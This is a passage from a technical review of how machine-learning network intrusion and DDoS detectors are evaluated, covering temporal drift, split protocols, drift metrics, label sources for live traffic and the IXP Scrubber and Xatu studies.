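The second rule prevents a classifier from using age as a shortcut. If all the harmless apps are from 2014 and all the malware from 2016, a classifier can separate them by any programming feature that Android introduced in 2015. Attack testbeds can break this rule too, because each attack usually runs for a short time while benign traffic continues for days.

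TESSERACT also provides a measure of how well performance holds up, the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is a score such as F1 in test period k, and there are N periods, then

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

A classifier with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 in three successive periods has an AUT of (0.75 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.65. Because AUT is a single number, a classifier that fails suddenly can have the same AUT as one that is mediocre throughout.

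In the later version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They trained classifiers on the 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the following four years. They report that unrealistic tests can hide a drop in performance of up to 50%. The paper's testing rules carry over to network traffic more easily than its figures. Ageing was less pronounced for Windows programs and PDF files, so the rate for Android apps does not indicate how fast a network detector ages.

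### The same dataset under three splits

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable*, a preprint from June 2026, compares a random split with two time-based splits on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The data consist of 875,951 flows in 15 classes. All three splits use 60% of the flows for training and 40% for testing, with the same features and model settings. LightGBM, like XGBoost, builds decision trees one after another.

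| Model | Random: macro-F1 | Within each class: macro-F1 | Whole dataset: macro-F1 | Whole dataset: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| LightGBM | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.025 | 0.057 |
| Neural network | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

The random forest scores 0.78 lower on the whole-dataset split than on the random split, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.80. The whole-dataset split left seven attack families out of training, and the forest identified none of their flows. The preprint attributes the drop mainly to unseen attacks rather than gradual change in known ones, because the within-class scores stayed close to the random ones.

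This explanation is plausible, but the recording lasted only ten days, and most attacks were much shorter. Slowloris ran for 41 minutes, so the within-class cut tested detectors on flows recorded minutes after the training flows. The stable scores are no evidence that performance would hold up for a year.

To check for leakage, the preprint also trained a model on shuffled labels. Its macro-F1 fell to 0.065, about what guessing among 15 classes would give. This check can catch some programming errors, but it can't detect whether related flows in both the training and test sets raised the original score, because shuffling gives a test flow's near-copies random labels that no longer help the model.

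The preprint also has only 160,939 benign flows after removing duplicates and incomplete records, whereas Campos started with about 13.5 million from the same dataset. The described cleaning doesn't explain such a large loss. The preprint lists SSH password guessing among the attacks that come after the cut, but the Canadian institute's timetable puts it on 14 February 2018, the first day of recording. If the list is right, the flows weren't in chronological order and the test was not a true cut by time, though the models would still have faced attack families missing from their training data.

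### How much of the collapse comes from the metric

An ordinary multiclass model can predict only the classes in its training data. If it has never trained on the HOIC attack, it can't label a flow "HOIC", so its F1 for that class will be 0. It might still label the flow as a different attack, which would raise an alarm, but macro-F1 counts that label as an error.

According to the preprint, the random forest detected only the benign class. Given that, the published macro-F1 (0.021) and weighted F1 (0.051) can both be right only if it labelled at least about three-quarters of the attack flows benign. The metric therefore exaggerates the collapse, but the detector still raised no alarm for most of the attacks.

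*Feature Selection Versus Feature Extraction for IoT Intrusion Detection Under Temporal Evaluation* (Abdessamad and Tazi, 2026) measured performance on both tasks, applying the same three kinds of split to an extract of ToN-IoT with 80% of the records for training. The table gives macro-F1 for a decision tree that used 47 combinations of the original features.

| Task | Random | Within each class | Whole dataset |
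|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or benign | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.737 |
| Ten classes | 0.931 | 0.859 | 0.143 |

The test period of the whole-dataset cut contained normal traffic, cross-site scripting and three attack types absent from training. These three types made up 41,043 of the 89,995 test records. A model that classified all the normal and cross-site scripting records correctly would still mislabel every unseen record. If it gave them all a single label other than normal or cross-site scripting, it would have two F1 scores of 1 and four of 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.33. No model could do better, so most of the fall in macro-F1 from 0.931 to 0.143 was unavoidable.

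That ceiling does not apply to the drop from 0.992 to 0.737, because a model can flag an unseen attack without naming its type. The size of the drop depended on the algorithm. With all 77 features, the decision tree's score fell from 0.992 to 0.718, while the score of a nearest-neighbour method, which labels each record according to the three most similar training records, fell only from 0.991 to 0.945. The nearest-neighbour method was never the best with a random split, but it was the best in six of ten attack-or-benign comparisons with the whole-dataset cut. Attacks also made up 30% of the training records but 60% of the test records, so unseen attack types weren't the only change.

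Abdessamad and Tazi point out that the within-class result provides little evidence about ageing. Normal traffic in their data spanned almost 26 days, but the attack types lasted between 93 seconds and about two and a half hours. The "later traffic" for the shortest attack was therefore the last few seconds of the same burst.

### Measuring how far the features have moved

The preprint also tested a random forest trained on the benign and DDoS flows of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on both days of CIC-DDoS2019. The two datasets had only 24 feature names in common, but matching different names for the same quantity raised the number of shared features to 45. Transfer failed on both days, with an MCC of −0.043 on the official training day and −0.078 on the official test day. The forest classified nearly all flows as benign, although about 97% were attacks.

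To find out how much the features had changed, the preprint used two common statistics. The population stability index (PSI) divides a feature's range into bins, here ten bins that each hold a tenth of the old data. If pᵢ is the share of old flows in bin i and qᵢ the share of new flows, then

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one of 0.25 or more means severe change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS) compares cumulative distributions. If F(x) is the share of flows with a value of at most x, then

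KS = the largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

KS is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose 50% of old flows last less than a second, but 80% of new flows do. With two bins split at one second, PSI is (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.42, and KS is at least 0.30.

Between the two datasets, 36 of the 45 features had a PSI of at least 0.25. The largest KS statistic was 0.79, for the length of the sender's shortest packet in a flow. Packet rates and the time between packets also changed a lot.

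However, a change in the share of attacks alone can produce much of this. Benign flows made up about 38% of the data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but 3% of CIC-DDoS2019. If a feature separated attacks from benign flows perfectly and each class looked the same in both datasets, its KS would still be 0.38 − 0.03 = 0.35, and its PSI could be about 1, four times the threshold for severe change. If the preprint pooled attack and benign flows, as it seems to have done, we can't tell from the count of 36 features how many changed within a class. The largest values are too high for the attack share to explain, so at least those features did change within a class.

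The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ageing, because the testbed and the attack methods changed as well as the date. PSI and KS examine one feature at a time and ignore the labels. They can rise because of a shift in a feature the detector doesn't use, which has no effect on its performance. A change in P(y|x), the probability that a flow with given features is an attack, can make the detector much less accurate without changing either statistic.

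### When a new threshold is enough

A detector may fail on new traffic just because its scores have shifted. If attacks now score 0.3 and benign flows 0.1, an alarm threshold of 0.5 misses every attack, but a threshold of 0.2 would catch them all. The preprint reports a test of a repair of this kind, Platt scaling, which converts a model's scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve. The curve was fitted to labelled flows from the earliest part of each CIC-DDoS2019 day and tested on the rest of that day, with the forest left unchanged.

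The table also gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

| Day of CIC-DDoS2019 | Share of flows used to recalibrate | MCC | False-positive rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training day | None | −0.043 | 0.6% | 0.928 |
| Training day | 1% | 0.065 | 3.7% | 0.407 |
| Training day | 5% | 0.262 | 14.7% | 0.140 |
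| Training day | 10% | 0.249 | 18.6% | 0.108 |
| Test day | None | −0.078 | 0.8% | 0.906 |
| Test day | 1% | 0.712 | 17.7% | 0.224 |
| Test day | 5% | 0.694 | 26.8% | 0.039 |
| Test day | 10% | 0.693 | 26.8% | 0.023 |

The calibration error fell to 0.11 or less on both days, but the forest became much better at separating attacks from benign traffic only on the test day. An operator who monitored only the calibration error would have thought both repairs had worked. The area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the two classes, was already 0.87 on the test day before recalibration, so the forest ranked flows well but had the wrong threshold. On the training day the area was only about 0.55, which reflects a poor ranking that a new threshold can't fix.

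Even a detector with the better result would be of little use on an ordinary network. If 0.1% of flows were attacks and the false-positive rate were 17.7%, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. The high MCC depends on a test in which almost all flows are attacks.

Recalibration also requires labels. One percent of the flows is about 21,000 labelled flows on the training day and 12,000 on the test day. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* notes that a recalibrated score describes reliability after labels from the new environment are available. The score doesn't predict how the detector will do against an attack that nobody has labelled yet.

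### Longer gaps between training and testing

To test how detectors age, researchers need recordings that are years apart but otherwise similar. Elangovan, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested five models on four public datasets from 2017 to 2024 in *Cross-Dataset Temporal and Semantic Generalization of Intrusion Detection Models*. Macro-F1 was between 0.84 and 0.96 when the models were trained and tested on the same dataset. It fell by about 0.20 to 0.27 when they were trained on company network traffic from 2017 and tested on internet of things traffic from 2023 and 2024. But cameras and thermostats behave differently from office computers in any year, so we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the six or seven years in between.

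Data from Locked Shields allow a closer comparison. In this annual exercise, run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, people attack and defend a large virtual network. For the master's thesis *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning and Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Leoste (2025) trained a random forest and a convolutional neural network on data from the 2023 exercise. Both had F1 scores above 99% on that year's data but did notably worse on the 2024 data. A year was evidently enough for a clear decline, but the organisers also change the network and the attacks between exercises, so the result reflects all three kinds of ageing and some redesign.

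*MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) covers the longest period on a single network. It uses real traffic from the link between Japan and the United States, with about three million flows from each of January 2011, 2016 and 2021. Tree-based models did well within a month but much worse across the years. A neural network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers declined less. Even within January 2011, all the models did worse than on CIC-IDS2017, where the tree-based ones were more than 99.8% accurate.

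The main weakness is the labels, because nobody knows which flows on the link were really attacks. Four anomaly detectors, each with three settings, raised alarms, and another program grouped the alarms and accepted or rejected each group. Schraven and colleagues counted every flow that matched an alarm as an attack, even when the program had rejected the alarm. Their models therefore learned to reproduce the output of older detectors. If ordinary traffic changed enough to alter what those detectors flagged, what counted as an attack changed too, and a model's score could fall even if it found real attacks just as well.

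None of these studies isolates the effect of time. The MAWIFlow data come closest because the link stayed the same, but scores on them measure agreement with other software. In Locked Shields, the attackers are known, but the network changes each year.

### Leaving out whole attack families

Researchers can simulate a new kind of attack by leaving a known attack family out of training, which also avoids most of the other changes that come with later traffic. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (Xu and Liu, 2025) did this on CIC-IDS2017. Two neural networks were nearly perfect on familiar attacks, but their recall dropped drastically on new ones. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) found that three detectors for industrial networks largely missed unknown attacks, and that most of those they did catch overlapped with attacks in the training data. *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection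 Systems* (Spanos and Kantzavelou, 2026) tested classifiers that used different numbers of features on unseen attacks, and describes near-perfect performance as an "illusion of model efficacy".

Zaro provides the most detailed results, from the corrected CIC-IDS2017 dataset. Each attack family was left out of training in turn, and four detectors were trained on benign traffic and the other five families. The table gives the share of the omitted family's flows that each detector identified, averaged over five runs, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. The transformer is a neural network that weighs features against one another. The isolation forest was trained only on benign traffic, so every attack was new to it.

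| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| DDoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
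| Mean | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% |

When the training data included every attack family, each of the four supervised detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks. The means weight all families equally, including web attacks, which have only 32 test flows. Weighting by flows raises recall to 85.1% for the random forest and 70.0% for XGBoost, because both models detect DoS and DDoS attacks well and those families are large.

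Some results also varied widely between runs. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs but less than 26% in the other three. The runs differed only in which flows they sampled and the models' random starting points, so a single run could have made the method look good or bad at finding new attacks.

An attack family can be hard to detect because it looks unlike the attacks in training or because it looks like benign traffic. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* favours similarity to benign traffic as the explanation, since the family that caused the most trouble in its tests was also the hardest to separate from benign traffic. Zaro's results suggest that the reason depends on the family. The isolation forest found 61% of port scans, so many of them look unusual, yet XGBoost caught fewer than 10%, presumably because it had learned traits of other attacks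 that port scans lack. The isolation forest found no password guessing, which suggests that these flows look much like ordinary traffic.

A high AUROC can hide such failures. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans, so it scored most of them above most benign flows. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack has to score above 99% of benign flows to raise an alarm, and only about a tenth of the port scans did.

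Zaro also had the tree-based detectors flag flows that they classified as benign with low confidence. With this option, a multiclass version of XGBoost found 52.7% of unseen attacks on average, up from 40.2%, but the random forest's detection rate fell from 76.2% to 67.0%. Some researchers use slightly altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, but they were a poor substitute here because every detector still caught at least 90.9% of them when the changes were kept within realistic limits.

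On the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest detected a mean of 83.3% of attacks from families omitted from training, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%. Both tree-based detectors caught all the unseen password guessing there, compared with 57.3% and 4.2% on CIC-IDS2017. Recall for an unseen attack therefore depends on the recording and on which other attacks remain in training. A shortcut that all the testbed's attacks share can also raise recall.

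On CIC-IDS2017, Zaro also left attack families out of training under a within-class time split. Mean detection of the omitted families fell further, to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the convolutional network. After a gap of only days, the false-positive rate on later benign traffic rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, which would mean roughly 50% more false alarms.

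## Tests on live networks and real DDoS attacks

Testbeds leave out much of what appears on a working network, such as traffic from real users, misconfigured machines, and attackers who choose their own targets and tools. Live traffic is therefore the strongest test of a detector, but also the hardest to score, because nobody knows the true label of every flow.

Suppose a network carries 10 million flows in a day, 1,000 of them attacks, and a detector flags 2,000. Analysts can investigate all 2,000, and if 800 are attacks, the precision is 40%. The 200 missed attack flows are among the 9,998,000 that raised no alarm. If the analysts checked 1,000 of these at random, they would have about a 2% chance of finding even one, so they would probably be unable to distinguish this detector from one that missed none. To measure recall, they need a separate record of when attacks happened.

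### Where labels for live traffic come from

One such record comes from internet exchange points, where many networks connect to pass traffic to one another. A network under attack can ask the others to drop all traffic to the attacked address, which is called blackholing. This takes the address offline but protects the rest of the network. Some networks ignore the request, so part of the unwanted traffic still crosses the exchange point, where researchers can record it.

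Other records come from honeypots and network telescopes. In an amplification attack, such as the memcached flood against GitHub, the attacker sends servers requests with the victim's address as the forged source, and the servers send large replies to the victim. A honeypot poses as one of these servers and records whom the attacker targets. If an attacker instead floods the victim directly from randomly forged addresses, the victim's replies go to those addresses, and some reach network telescopes, which are blocks of unused addresses that researchers monitor.

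| Source of labels | What it records | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Blackholing requests | Addresses that operators wanted cut off | Includes harmless traffic to the same address and misses victims who made no request |
| Honeypots | Attacks that use the decoy | Misses attacks through other servers and may mistake scans for attacks |
| Unused address space | Victims' replies to forged addresses | Misses attacks that don't forge addresses at random |
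| Commercial defence alerts | Attacks that the product recognised | Misses whatever the product misses |
| Analysts | Traffic that somebody investigated | Rarely covers traffic that raised no alarm |
| Test attacks | Attacks that the researchers launched | Covers only the tools they chose |

These sources overlap surprisingly little. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compares ten datasets from telescopes, honeypots and companies that defend against DDoS, and warns that one observatory may miss attacks that another detects. In *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021), a worldwide honeypot network recorded only 8.18% of the attacks visible at an exchange point. The exchange point detected less than 1% of the honeypots' targets, probably in part because the researchers ignored smaller attacks there. *The Far Side of DNS Amplification* (2021) reports about 1,100 attacks detected by both an exchange point and honeypots,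 or 4.2% of the exchange point's events and 3.5% of the honeypots'.

With so little overlap, a detector's score depends heavily on who supplied the labels. If researchers used honeypot records to score a perfect detector at an exchange point, most of its correct alarms could count as false alarms. Honeypot traffic isn't easy to label either, and Campos notes that two older honeypot datasets, Kyoto 2006+ and Twente, have uncertain labels.

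Analysts can examine an incident in more detail, but their time is expensive. *The Cross-Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022) attributes the lack of real deployments and researchers' reliance on the same outdated data to the cost of expert labels. Even experts can't label everything. At the US supercomputing centre described earlier, the cause of nearly a quarter of the alerts remained unknown.

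### IXP Scrubber's labels

Wichtlhuber, Strehle and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test on real DDoS traffic, described in *IXP Scrubber*. They trained a detector on blackholing requests at five exchange points in Europe and the United States, using three months of traffic from four and two years from the fifth.

Wichtlhuber and colleagues found that blackholed traffic was below 0.1% of the total in 90% of the minutes they examined. For each minute, they kept the blackholed flows and sampled about as many others, sent to about as many addresses. This left more than 225 million flows, roughly half of them blackholed. Because the two classes had similar numbers of flows per address, the detector couldn't simply flag busy addresses. They also withheld the target's address and network from the detector so that it couldn't learn who tends to request blackholing.

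About 87.5% of the blackholed traffic came from ports well known for DDoS attacks, compared with 7.5% of the other traffic. Up to 12.5% of the "attack" traffic may therefore be harmless. Blackholing requests are a weaker sign of an attack. At one large European exchange point, only a third of 34,000 blackholing events over 104 days coincided with signs of DDoS. Both figures can be right if real attacks produce most of the blackholed traffic and the other events produce very little. Some requests also come from software that detects attacks automatically, so the labels partly depend on the output of older detectors.

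IXP Scrubber first searches for simple rules, such as "UDP traffic from port 123 usually goes to a blackholed address", which operators can read and switch on or off. It then summarises all the traffic that each address receives in a minute and classifies the address as under attack or not. The summary includes, for example, the five source ports that sent the most bytes. The detector replaces each port or source address *x* with its "weight of evidence":

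WoE(x) = ln(P(x | blackholed) / P(x | not blackholed))

If a port accounts for 20% of blackholed flows but only 0.5% of the others, its weight is ln(40), or about 3.7. A port or address that is new to the detector gets a weight of 0, so it counts neither for nor against an attack.

### Attacks bought as a check

Wichtlhuber and colleagues checked the detector against more certain labels by using attacks that one of the exchange points had bought from DDoS-for-hire services and aimed at its own machines. Each attack used the cheapest package, at $15, and lasted less than five minutes. The table shows F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. The middle column shows results for a random split of the blackholing data, and attacks made up about half of every test set.

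| Model | Blackholing data | Bought attacks |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.978 | 0.963 |
| Decision tree | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| Neural network | 0.985 | 0.631 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.978 | 0.425 |
| Readable rules alone | – | 0.917 |
| Random guessing | 0.511 | 0.530 |

Wichtlhuber and colleagues describe performance on the two sets as comparable, and argue that the choice of model matters less than the data and how they are prepared. Performance was comparable for XGBoost, the support vector machine and the decision tree, but not for the neural network or naive Bayes. The neural network had the second-best score on the blackholing data, so anyone relying on the random split could have deployed it with confidence, yet it did little better than guessing on the bought attacks. Naive Bayes did worse than guessing on those attacks.

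The readable rules did well for such a simple method, catching about 85% of the bought attacks and raising false alarms on about 6% of the benign records (the paper swaps its false-positive and false-negative rates).

The attacks that the researchers bought crossed one of the five exchange points that supplied the training data, and they took place before most of that data was recorded. The test is therefore neither an external nor a temporal validation. It is useful because the researchers knew which traffic was an attack without relying on a blackholing request.

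These scores don't measure how many false alarms an operator would get. On the blackholing data, XGBoost had a recall of 98.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. If one record in 1,000 were an attack instead of one in two, only about one alarm in 13 would be real. The researchers ran the system at all five exchange points but never let it drop traffic, so they could not learn how customers would react to its mistakes.

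### Moving the detector and letting it age

Wichtlhuber and colleagues also trained models at each exchange point and tested them at the others. Models trained at the largest exchange point did reasonably well at two of the other four, but many transfers failed badly, and no algorithm was consistently the best. The servers that attackers abused were almost entirely different between exchange points, so the server addresses a model had learned at one site were of little use at another.

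Transfer worked much better when each site calculated its own weights of evidence and used only the classifier from another site. F0.5 then rose above 0.98, except between very small exchange points. The classifier had learned that traffic from sources with high weights is suspicious, and the new site supplied the weights.

This result is useful for an operator with several sites, but it isn't strictly external validation, because the weights come from blackholing labels at the new site. A company without such labels couldn't use the method. The labels were also unusually consistent, because the same organisation runs all five exchange points and offers the same blackholing service at each.

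When XGBoost trained on only one day of data, its F0.5 score soon fell below 0.90. At one American exchange point, a model trained on the first month stayed above 0.90 for the rest of the three-month recording, with a median of 0.989. Retraining every day on the previous month raised the median only to 0.993, but the score never fell below 0.95. Retraining thus mainly reduced the number of days with low scores. It takes little extra work here because operators already produce labels as part of their job.

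The two-year recording shows how the detector learns a new kind of attack. As operators began to blackhole floods that used a particular protocol, the weight of that protocol's port rose, and XGBoost became better at detecting the attack without anyone at the exchange point having to write a new rule. But somebody still had to recognise the first attacks and request blackholing, so this experiment doesn't show that the system can detect an attack nobody has labelled.

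The results also apply mainly to amplification attacks, which have characteristic ports and packet sizes. They provide little evidence about Slowloris or floods of ordinary-looking web requests.

### From 99% in the laboratory to 92% on a real server

Alnahari and Ahmad (2025), in *How existing machine learning models for DDoS detection differ in performance*, compare laboratory and real traffic more directly. They rented a cloud server, offered no public services on it, and recorded the incoming traffic for 12 hours a day over 28 months. A random forest scored about 99% on CIC-DDoS2019 and Bot-IoT, but 92.5% on this traffic when they used equal numbers of attack and benign records.

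| Dataset | Benign records | Attack records | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 88,581 | 88,581 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Bot-IoT | 9,543 | 9,543 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Real server | 45,008 | 45,008 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Real server | 200,000 | 45,008 | 94.9% | 89% | 91% |
| Real server | 1,000,000 | 45,008 | 98.6% | 84.8% | 90.4% |

Alnahari and Ahmad trained a separate random forest on each dataset, so the 92.5% is an internal validation result on a third dataset. It doesn't show how a detector trained on laboratory data performs on the server's traffic. A forest trained on CIC-DDoS2019 might have done far worse on that traffic, or possibly better.

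The labels are a bigger problem. Alnahari and Ahmad seem to have based them on the request rate. They labelled records with one request per second as benign, discarded those between 1 and 70, and apparently treated the faster ones as attacks. Some of the fast traffic may have come from aggressive scanners. Nobody had a reason to visit the server, so the benign class was not normal traffic either, and the forest was learning to separate unsolicited traffic by its request rate.

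Discarding the middle rates should have made this task easier. In an early run with a million benign records, the forest scored 100% on every measure. Alnahari and Ahmad suspected that it was favouring the much larger benign class, but then it would have missed attacks and its recall would have been below 100%. More likely, the features revealed the request rate and therefore the label. Alnahari and Ahmad don't explain why a later run with almost the same numbers of records scored lower.

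The scores in the last two rows overstate how well attacks were detected. They are consistent with one another only if recall is an average over both classes. Recall for attacks alone is then about 80% with 200,000 benign records and 70% with a million, even as accuracy rises to 98.6%. Alnahari and Ahmad ran no equivalent test on the laboratory datasets, where they made attacks more common rather than rarer.

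The study shows that a random forest can score well below 99% on data from outside a testbed, but it can't establish how much of the gap is due to real traffic and how much to the labels.

### Looking for laboratory attacks in real traffic

Researchers can also compare a benchmark with real traffic without labelling that traffic. They identify the features a model uses to recognise an attack in the benchmark, then check whether flows with the same profile occur on a working network. Models trained on two benchmarks, Kitsune and TII-SSRC-23, relied on entirely different features for the same type of attack. Some of the Kitsune profiles resembled patterns in traces from a Japanese research network, but were less varied. The TII-SSRC-23 profiles were even simpler.

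A matching profile doesn't prove that the real flows were attacks, and a missing match could just mean that nobody launched that attack during the recording. The disagreement between the benchmarks is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on labels for the real traffic. At least one of the two sets of profiles must describe traits that not all attacks of that type share.

### Why so few detectors reach a live network

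Sommer and Paxson raised many of these problems in 2010, in *Outside the Closed World*. They noticed that operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite years of research and its success in other fields. One explanation they gave was that learning algorithms are better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at finding something new, which researchers often wanted intrusion detectors to do.

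They also pointed to the harm that errors can cause. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Normal traffic varies enormously, good training data are scarce, and an operator can't tell what happened from an alarm that only marks traffic as unusual. They thought sound evaluation could be harder than building the detector.

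Fourteen years later, Husák, Manoj and Kumar (2024), in *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection*, thought little had changed. They consulted experts from industry and universities and searched GitHub for working systems. Most of the projects they found could only process datasets, not live traffic. They also noted that researchers commonly assume a model will fail on a live network but have no proof, perhaps because few people publish negative results.

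Husák and colleagues knew of no long-term measurements that an operator could use to decide whether to retrain monthly or yearly. IXP Scrubber had already provided some for DDoS at exchange points, though the daily retraining it supports assumes a steady supply of labels. For quieter attacks, such measurements still seem to be lacking.

One way to reduce the need for local attack labels is to train the model on attacks from a public dataset and normal traffic from the operator's own network. This gives the model realistic background traffic but, as with XeNIDS, it may simply learn to flag traffic from another network. Tests that add recorded attacks to live traffic have the same weakness. Launching the attacks across the real network, as in the IXP Scrubber test, reduces this risk.

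Detection scores also leave out much of what an operator needs to know. Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023), in *SoK*, argue that practitioners are sceptical because papers concentrate on outperforming earlier methods and neglect practical matters such as hardware. They propose a "pragmatic assessment" that also covers these matters, and they tested existing methods in hundreds of configurations, on four hardware platforms and against various kinds of adversary. They also checked their claims in a user study with security practitioners. They concluded that published research hardly allows anyone to estimate the value of machine learning for intrusion detection.

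There is still little evidence from large operators. *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) describes a lack of research on deploying such models in the defences of internet service providers.

### What the successful systems had in common

Like IXP Scrubber, *Xatu* (Xu, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2022) reports encouraging results. It tested a detector on traffic from a large internet service provider that already had a commercial DDoS defence. The detector uses additional signals to help that defence react sooner. It would have let the defence filter out up to 44.1% more anomalous traffic and cut the median detection delay by 9.5 minutes.

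The labels came from the commercial product's own alerts. They work well for measuring whether Xatu can recognise the same attacks earlier, but they can't be used to test whether it finds attacks that the product misses, because an alarm about such an attack would count as false.

Both systems trained on the kind of traffic they were meant to protect, and both got their labels from work that operators were already doing. As a result, they could collect far more real attacks than analysts could have labelled by hand, and IXP Scrubber could keep retraining. Both looked only for DDoS attacks, which send a lot of traffic to one target, so a detector can combine evidence from many flows before it raises an alarm.

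Xatu supplements an existing defence product, and IXP Scrubber gives operators rules they can inspect and decide whether to accept. In a small trial, two network operators and three of the researchers each reviewed 38 of these rules in under seven minutes on average. The rules they accepted would have dropped 77% of the bought attack traffic and 0.43% of the benign traffic.

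## How to design a validation study

Each claim about a detector needs its own kind of test. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each of six common claims.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| It separates these flows | A random split or cross-validation, with all copies of a flow on the same side and a trivial baseline for comparison |
| It detects new runs of known attacks | Whole campaigns held out, with other campaigns by the same tools in the training data |
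| It works later | An unchanged model, tested on benign traffic and attacks from several periods after all the training data |
| It works on another network | The same model, scaling and threshold on a network that other people built, or on several such networks if the claim is about networks in general |
| It detects new attack types | Each attack family left out of training in turn, at a false-positive rate fixed beforehand |
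| An operator can use it | False alarms per day on the operator's own traffic, and a trial with the staff who would handle them |

A detector that passes one of these tests may well fail the next. The last claim also involves measurements that have little to do with detection. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation...* (Tolay, 2026) proposes, but does not report, several for a device that blocks attacks automatically, including the delay between detection and blocking, memory use, how reliably a block can be undone and how much legitimate traffic still gets through.

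### How common the mistakes are

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) defines ten pitfalls and reports how often they appeared in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Four of the papers were about network intrusion detection. Sampling bias, meaning data that don't represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, meaning training with information that wouldn't be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls.

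The team picked the papers as typical examples, not at random, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the field. A pitfall also doesn't prove a paper's result is wrong. Still, the 49 authors who answered a follow-up survey agreed with 63% of the findings on average, and all accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall.

Leakage is a problem in other sciences too. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reviews from 17 fields that had identified leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, including 22 of the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues examined. These are counts of known cases, so they don't show what share of all papers has leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan also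 define leakage broadly, including shortcuts and test data from the wrong population as well as duplicates and faulty preprocessing.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars in detail and found errors in four. Those four were the only ones that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. With the errors corrected, the complex models had no substantial advantage. An unexpectedly good score is therefore a reason to check for leakage before looking for another explanation.

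### State the claim and audit the data

The first step is to write down the claim, the main measure and the result that would count as failure. The claim should be specific enough to be shown false, such as "The detector finds at least 90% of flood campaigns on networks like ours, with at most 100 false alarms a day", rather than "The detector generalises well". Fernández-Barrios and colleagues put the protocol for each confirmatory stage of their retraining study under version control before running it, with rules that a program could apply to the results. This takes little effort and makes it harder to change the success criterion after seeing the scores.

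Researchers can also narrow their claims. Arp and colleagues counted a pitfall as absent if a paper had narrowed its claims to allow for it. A paper about a faster training algorithm may need only the first row of the table above if its abstract doesn't claim protection against new attacks.

The data audit comes next, before anyone trains a serious model. It should cover exact duplicates, the highest score that any single feature achieves for each attack class, and the labels. To check the labels, somebody has to compare a random sample of flows from each class with the original packets. If 60 independently chosen flows from a class contain no wrong label, the error rate in that class is probably below 5%. The sample should cover as many campaigns as possible, because a labelling rule that fails usually fails for a whole campaign.

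Arp and colleagues advise against deleting test flows whose labels remain doubtful, such as the failed connections in CIC-IDS2017, because a deployed detector will have to classify such flows too. A study can report its results twice, once with these flows labeled as attacks and once as benign, to show how much the results depend on the choice.

### Choose what to hold out

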